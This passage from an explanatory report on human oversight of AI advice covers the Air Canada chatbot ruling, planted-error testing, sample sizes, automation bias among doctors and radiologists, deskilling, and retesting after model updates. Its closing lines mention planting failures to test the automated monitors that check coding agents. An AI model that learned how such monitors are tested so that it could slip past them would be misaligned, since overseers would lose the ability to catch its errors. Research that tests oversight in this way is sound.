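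The chatbot's reply contained a link to a page with the correct rule, so Moffatt could have checked the answer. The tribunal still found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot, since customers had no reason to think that one part of the airline's website was more accurate than another. A company therefore can't assume that adding links to its chatbot's answers makes users responsible for the errors.

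In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the reply, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The complaint alerted the airline to an error that could have misled other customers. Moffatt still had to wait another year for the tribunal to order the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Many people would have given up over a sum that small, so an airline that counted only successful claims would not have learned how many other customers its chatbot had misled.

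## Testing the design with real users over time

Complaints and appeals reveal only the mistakes that people notice. To find out how many they miss, a designer has to know which answers are wrong before users see them. In a planted-error test, the designer mixes deliberately wrong advice with correct advice and compares how often people accept each.

Many of the online experiments in earlier sections worked this way, but their participants had little to lose and usually left within an hour. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of people overseeing AI use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. A design that does well in such a study still needs to be tested with the people who will use it, on their own kind of work, for long enough that the novelty wears off.

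### Planting errors safely

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports a small test of this kind with 12 experienced teachers. The teachers scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored each video alone, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the AI's scores by at least two points.

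They had changed 34 scores but counted only 26. They left out errors that a teacher couldn't have identified from the video, and those where the experts didn't clearly agree on the right score. Without this step, researchers would fault people for accepting mistakes that nobody could have caught.

The teachers could partly tell when the AI was wrong. In a random pairing of one planted error with one sound AI score, they would have agreed less with the planted error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The AI was also useful, since its unaltered scores reduced the teachers' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, 12 people and 12 videos are too few for a precise estimate.

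Dong and colleagues told the teachers that the AI could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but not that anyone had planted errors. People who know exactly what to look for will look harder than usual. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) also withheld this information, but they told participants in the consent form that the study required some deception and that the researchers would explain it fully afterwards.

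A workplace could do the same by asking staff to agree to occasional unannounced tests. The safest material is past cases with known outcomes. If a planted error goes into live work, separate software must stop anyone from acting on it, as when Anthropic changed only the displayed text of a command. The tester should reveal the error as soon as the person has decided, so nobody keeps believing it. An employer who punishes people for missing planted errors will probably teach them to reject everything doubtful, including good advice.

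### How many people a test needs

In the meal experiment, forcing designs cut acceptance of wrong advice from 64% to 48%. Someone who wants to check for an effect of this size has to choose two risks of a mistaken conclusion. By convention, a test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a difference of the expected size. If each person sees one planted error, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

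n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates, and 7.85 comes from the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power. The calculation is 7.85 × (0.2304 + 0.2496) / 0.0256, or about 147 people per group. A slightly more exact formula gives 150, so the test needs about 300 people in all. Detecting a drop half as large, from 64% to 56%, would need about 590 people per group.

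Planting several errors per person reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next. The table assumes a correlation of 0.2 between one person's responses to different errors.

| Planted errors per person | People per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 150 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 5 | 54 |
| 10 | 42 |

With this correlation, no number of planted errors could bring the group below 30 people.

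Side effects are harder to detect. The same forcing designs seem to have lowered agreement with correct advice from about 72% to 67%. Detecting that drop would take about 1,330 people per group if each person saw one piece of correct advice, or about 380 if each saw nine. A test with 150 people per group could therefore confirm that friction prevents errors but miss that it also leads people to reject some good advice.

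Waiting for natural errors instead would take far longer. If a system is wrong once in 100 answers, each group would have to read about 15,000 answers to see 150 errors, and someone would have to check every answer to find the errors.

### When errors are rare

In laboratory experiments, the AI is often wrong at least a quarter of the time so that researchers can collect enough errors. Errors may be much rarer in a good product, and people tend to watch less closely. Older research summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) found that people monitoring for a rare signal get worse at detecting it as it becomes rarer and the session goes on, and that operators check automation less as its failure rate drops.

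In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined how the rarity of cancerous blood cells affects people looking for them without AI advice. Students classified images of cells as cancerous or not, knowing what share of each batch was cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. When cancerous cells were more common, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

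Part of this shift is sensible, since a doubtful image is more likely to be harmless when cancer is rare. But it is a poor habit where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. Epping and colleagues also found that taking the majority view of seven people at the 10% rate missed more cancerous cells than the average individual did, because most individuals missed most of them.

In a second experiment, people labeled medical images on a commercial platform. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the ordinary images, which were mixed with practice images that gave people feedback. When half of the practice images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images. Planted errors with immediate feedback might likewise keep reviewers of AI output alert, though this has not been tested. They would probably also lead reviewers to reject more correct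 output.

Planted errors have to stay rare when they are used to measure reviewers' behavior rather than train them. A reviewer who handles 200 items a week and normally meets two errors could receive one planted error a week without much change in the overall error rate. Twenty a week would make the reviewer much more suspicious, so the results would not reflect their normal behavior.

AI can also change how common a problem is among the cases people review. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that when AI sorts scans by risk, radiologists read lists with an unusual share of cancers, which may change how readily they flag a concern without their noticing.

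### Other differences from the laboratory

Feedback may matter more than the error rate. Jones and colleagues had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people did not learn to distrust an assistant that was consistently wrong. People relied heavily on the assistants from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of errors.

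How soon people learn whether an answer was right depends on their work. A programmer may see a test fail within seconds, while a doctor may never learn whether a diagnosis was right if the patient goes elsewhere. Testers should therefore show participants the correct answers only if real users would see them equally soon.

Differences in incentives and workload could shift the results in either direction. A doctor who could lose a licence has more reason to check the AI's output than a test participant paid a flat fee, but the doctor also has patients waiting. A realistic test therefore needs the normal staff working under their normal workload, which can cause approval fatigue.

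### Radiologists and doctors who received wrong advice

Professional expertise helps people reject wrong advice, but often not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

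| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw an AI suggestion for every scan, so these figures don't show how often they would have been right without one. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that experts can be misled, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens in a clinic.

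A large Swedish trial with real patients had more favourable results. According to Sánchez, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds, some of which the radiologists may have missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76). The trial measured the combined result of people and AI, so radiologists may still have accepted some of the AI's errors even though patients benefited overall.

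Language models pose a different problem because they give reasons for their diagnoses. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, registered a trial of how doctors respond when the diagnosis is wrong, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors, recruited in Pakistan, had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

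Doctors who received recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores are averages over all six cases, so if the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large. The errors lowered scores even though every doctor had taken the training, but without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether the training helped.

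*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, showed 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark test, and a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers derived the ratings and colours from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

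The result supports warnings that single out doubtful answers rather than general disclaimers. But the group received the benchmark figure and the case-by-case rating together, so either could have caused the improvement. A score averaged over all six cases also can't show whether the ratings led doctors to reject some sound recommendations.

Planted-error trials of this kind don't measure the opposite failure, when users reject correct advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases, half with access to GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A tester who counted only accepted errors would have missed how little the doctors gained from a model that outperformed them.

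### Reading before and after seeing the AI's view

A tester can measure the AI's influence more directly by having the same people judge the same cases with and without it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did this with nine readers, who looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain). The AI had marked something harmless as an aneurysm on ten of the scans. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it. The figures were 60.0% and 46.7% for moderately experienced readers, and 63.3% both times for very experienced readers. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the AI may influence very experienced readers more than it appears to.

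An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also spent less time looking at these cancers when they used AI. Planted errors should therefore include omissions, such as a missing drug interaction, as well as false statements. The study was small and used an unusually high share of AI errors, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary screening.

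The order in which people judge a case with and without AI matters. If they judge it alone and then immediately see the AI's view, as the teachers in Dong and colleagues' study did, the first judgement may itself act as friction. They may also improve because they look twice. To rule this out, a tester can add a group that takes a second look without AI. Another method is to separate the two judgements by several weeks and give half of the people the AI version first.

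### Trust after the first week

People tested on their first day with a system may be at their most enthusiastic. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) asked students how their trust in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had changed.

| Change in trust | After first use | After extended use |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 49.3% | 39.4% |
| Stayed the same | 33.8% | 23.9% |
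| Fell | 16.9% | 36.6% |

Longer use doesn't always make people more sceptical. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, whichever version they used. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time even though they recognised its imperfections. One possible reason for the difference is that code often fails visibly, while people may never notice that a chatbot's answer was weak.

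A change in users' trust may be justified, whether it rises because the system is good or falls because they have discovered its faults. To find out whether it is, a designer could repeat a planted-error test in the first week, after a month and after three months, with new errors each time. The analysis should include people who stopped using the system, because the remaining users alone will make it look better liked than it is.

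### Whether people lose their skill

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the best-known evidence on whether automation erodes people's skills, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

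The drop is worrying because the 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. But the study was observational, and the patients in the two periods differed in sex and sedation rates. The researchers adjusted for some differences, though others may remain. Zhou notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) adds that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. The expert also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill within three months and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

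The doctors in the study were still using the software for other patients, so it did not test what happens when AI is taken away, though people sometimes describe it that way. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) did test this. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

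| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did reliably worse after the software was removed than before. The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but they showed no lasting gain after adjusting for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the result is consistent with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so it doesn't rule out a loss more than half as large as the one in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues also left out polyps under 5 millimetres, which the Polish study counted if they were adenomas.

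Both results could be correct if doctors pay less attention while they expect help and recover once the help is gone. Even a temporary lapse would matter to an employer on days when the software fails. To detect it, the employer has to measure how well people work unaided before introducing the AI, and again at intervals afterward.

### Retesting when the model changes

When a developer replaces a model, users' knowledge of its weak points goes out of date, and even a better model can lead people to accept more errors. For example, a pharmacy assistant might use a chatbot that is correct on 85% of drug pairs and 70% of longer lists. She knows it struggles with lists, so she checks every one and catches all 30 errors in every 100 lists. A new version is correct on 97% of pairs and 75% of lists. After a month of nearly perfect answers about pairs, she stops checking the lists, and 25 errors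 per 100 lists get through.

After each replacement, the designer should repeat the tests that the old design depended on:

- accuracy on each kind of question, including misses and false alarms
- whether the new model's stated confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones
- whether the thresholds for warnings and friction still pick out the risky moments
- whether quotations and links still support the claims beside them
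- a small planted-error test with users, starting with the highest-stakes tasks

Software can do most of the first four in a day, so the test with people takes the longest. The designer should also consider cancelling any standing permissions that users gave to the old version. If the supplier allows it, the designer can keep using a fixed version, as Dong and colleagues did with Gemini 3 Flash, and finish testing before switching.

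A system can also be unreliable without any visible change. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. In a later evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't easily tell how the model performed overall. Regular checks on a fresh random sample of cases would also show whether a model has become less accurate because its users or their questions have changed.

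### Signs that review has stopped working

Between tests, a designer can look for warning signs in ordinary records. Each sign can have a harmless explanation.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| People approve nearly everything | The system is nearly always right | Check a random sample of approved output |
| Hard cases take no longer than easy ones | The "hard" cases aren't harder to judge | Compare the times with how long it takes to read the material |
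| People accept right and wrong advice equally often | They lack the information to tell them apart | Ask experts with plenty of time to find the same errors |

An approval rate becomes informative when the designer also knows the error rate. If a sample suggests that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong but reviewers reject only 5, they must have accepted at least 45 errors, even if all 5 rejections were correct. Decision times can be just as informative, because a reviewer who approves a 600-word report after ten seconds hasn't read it.

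*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking a sample of cases where people agreed with the AI, and requiring a written reason whether they agree or disagree. Agreeing is easier if only disagreement requires a reason. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) adds other signs to watch, including the quality of people's overrides, how often they pass cases to someone senior, and whether they could change the outcome. Sánchez proposes tracking how often doctors disagree with the AI, but notes that nobody has yet shown this predicts safety.

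*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how the evaluation group Apollo Research planted failures to test the automated monitors that check coding agents at Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper found no similar published test of the employees who review what those monitors flag.
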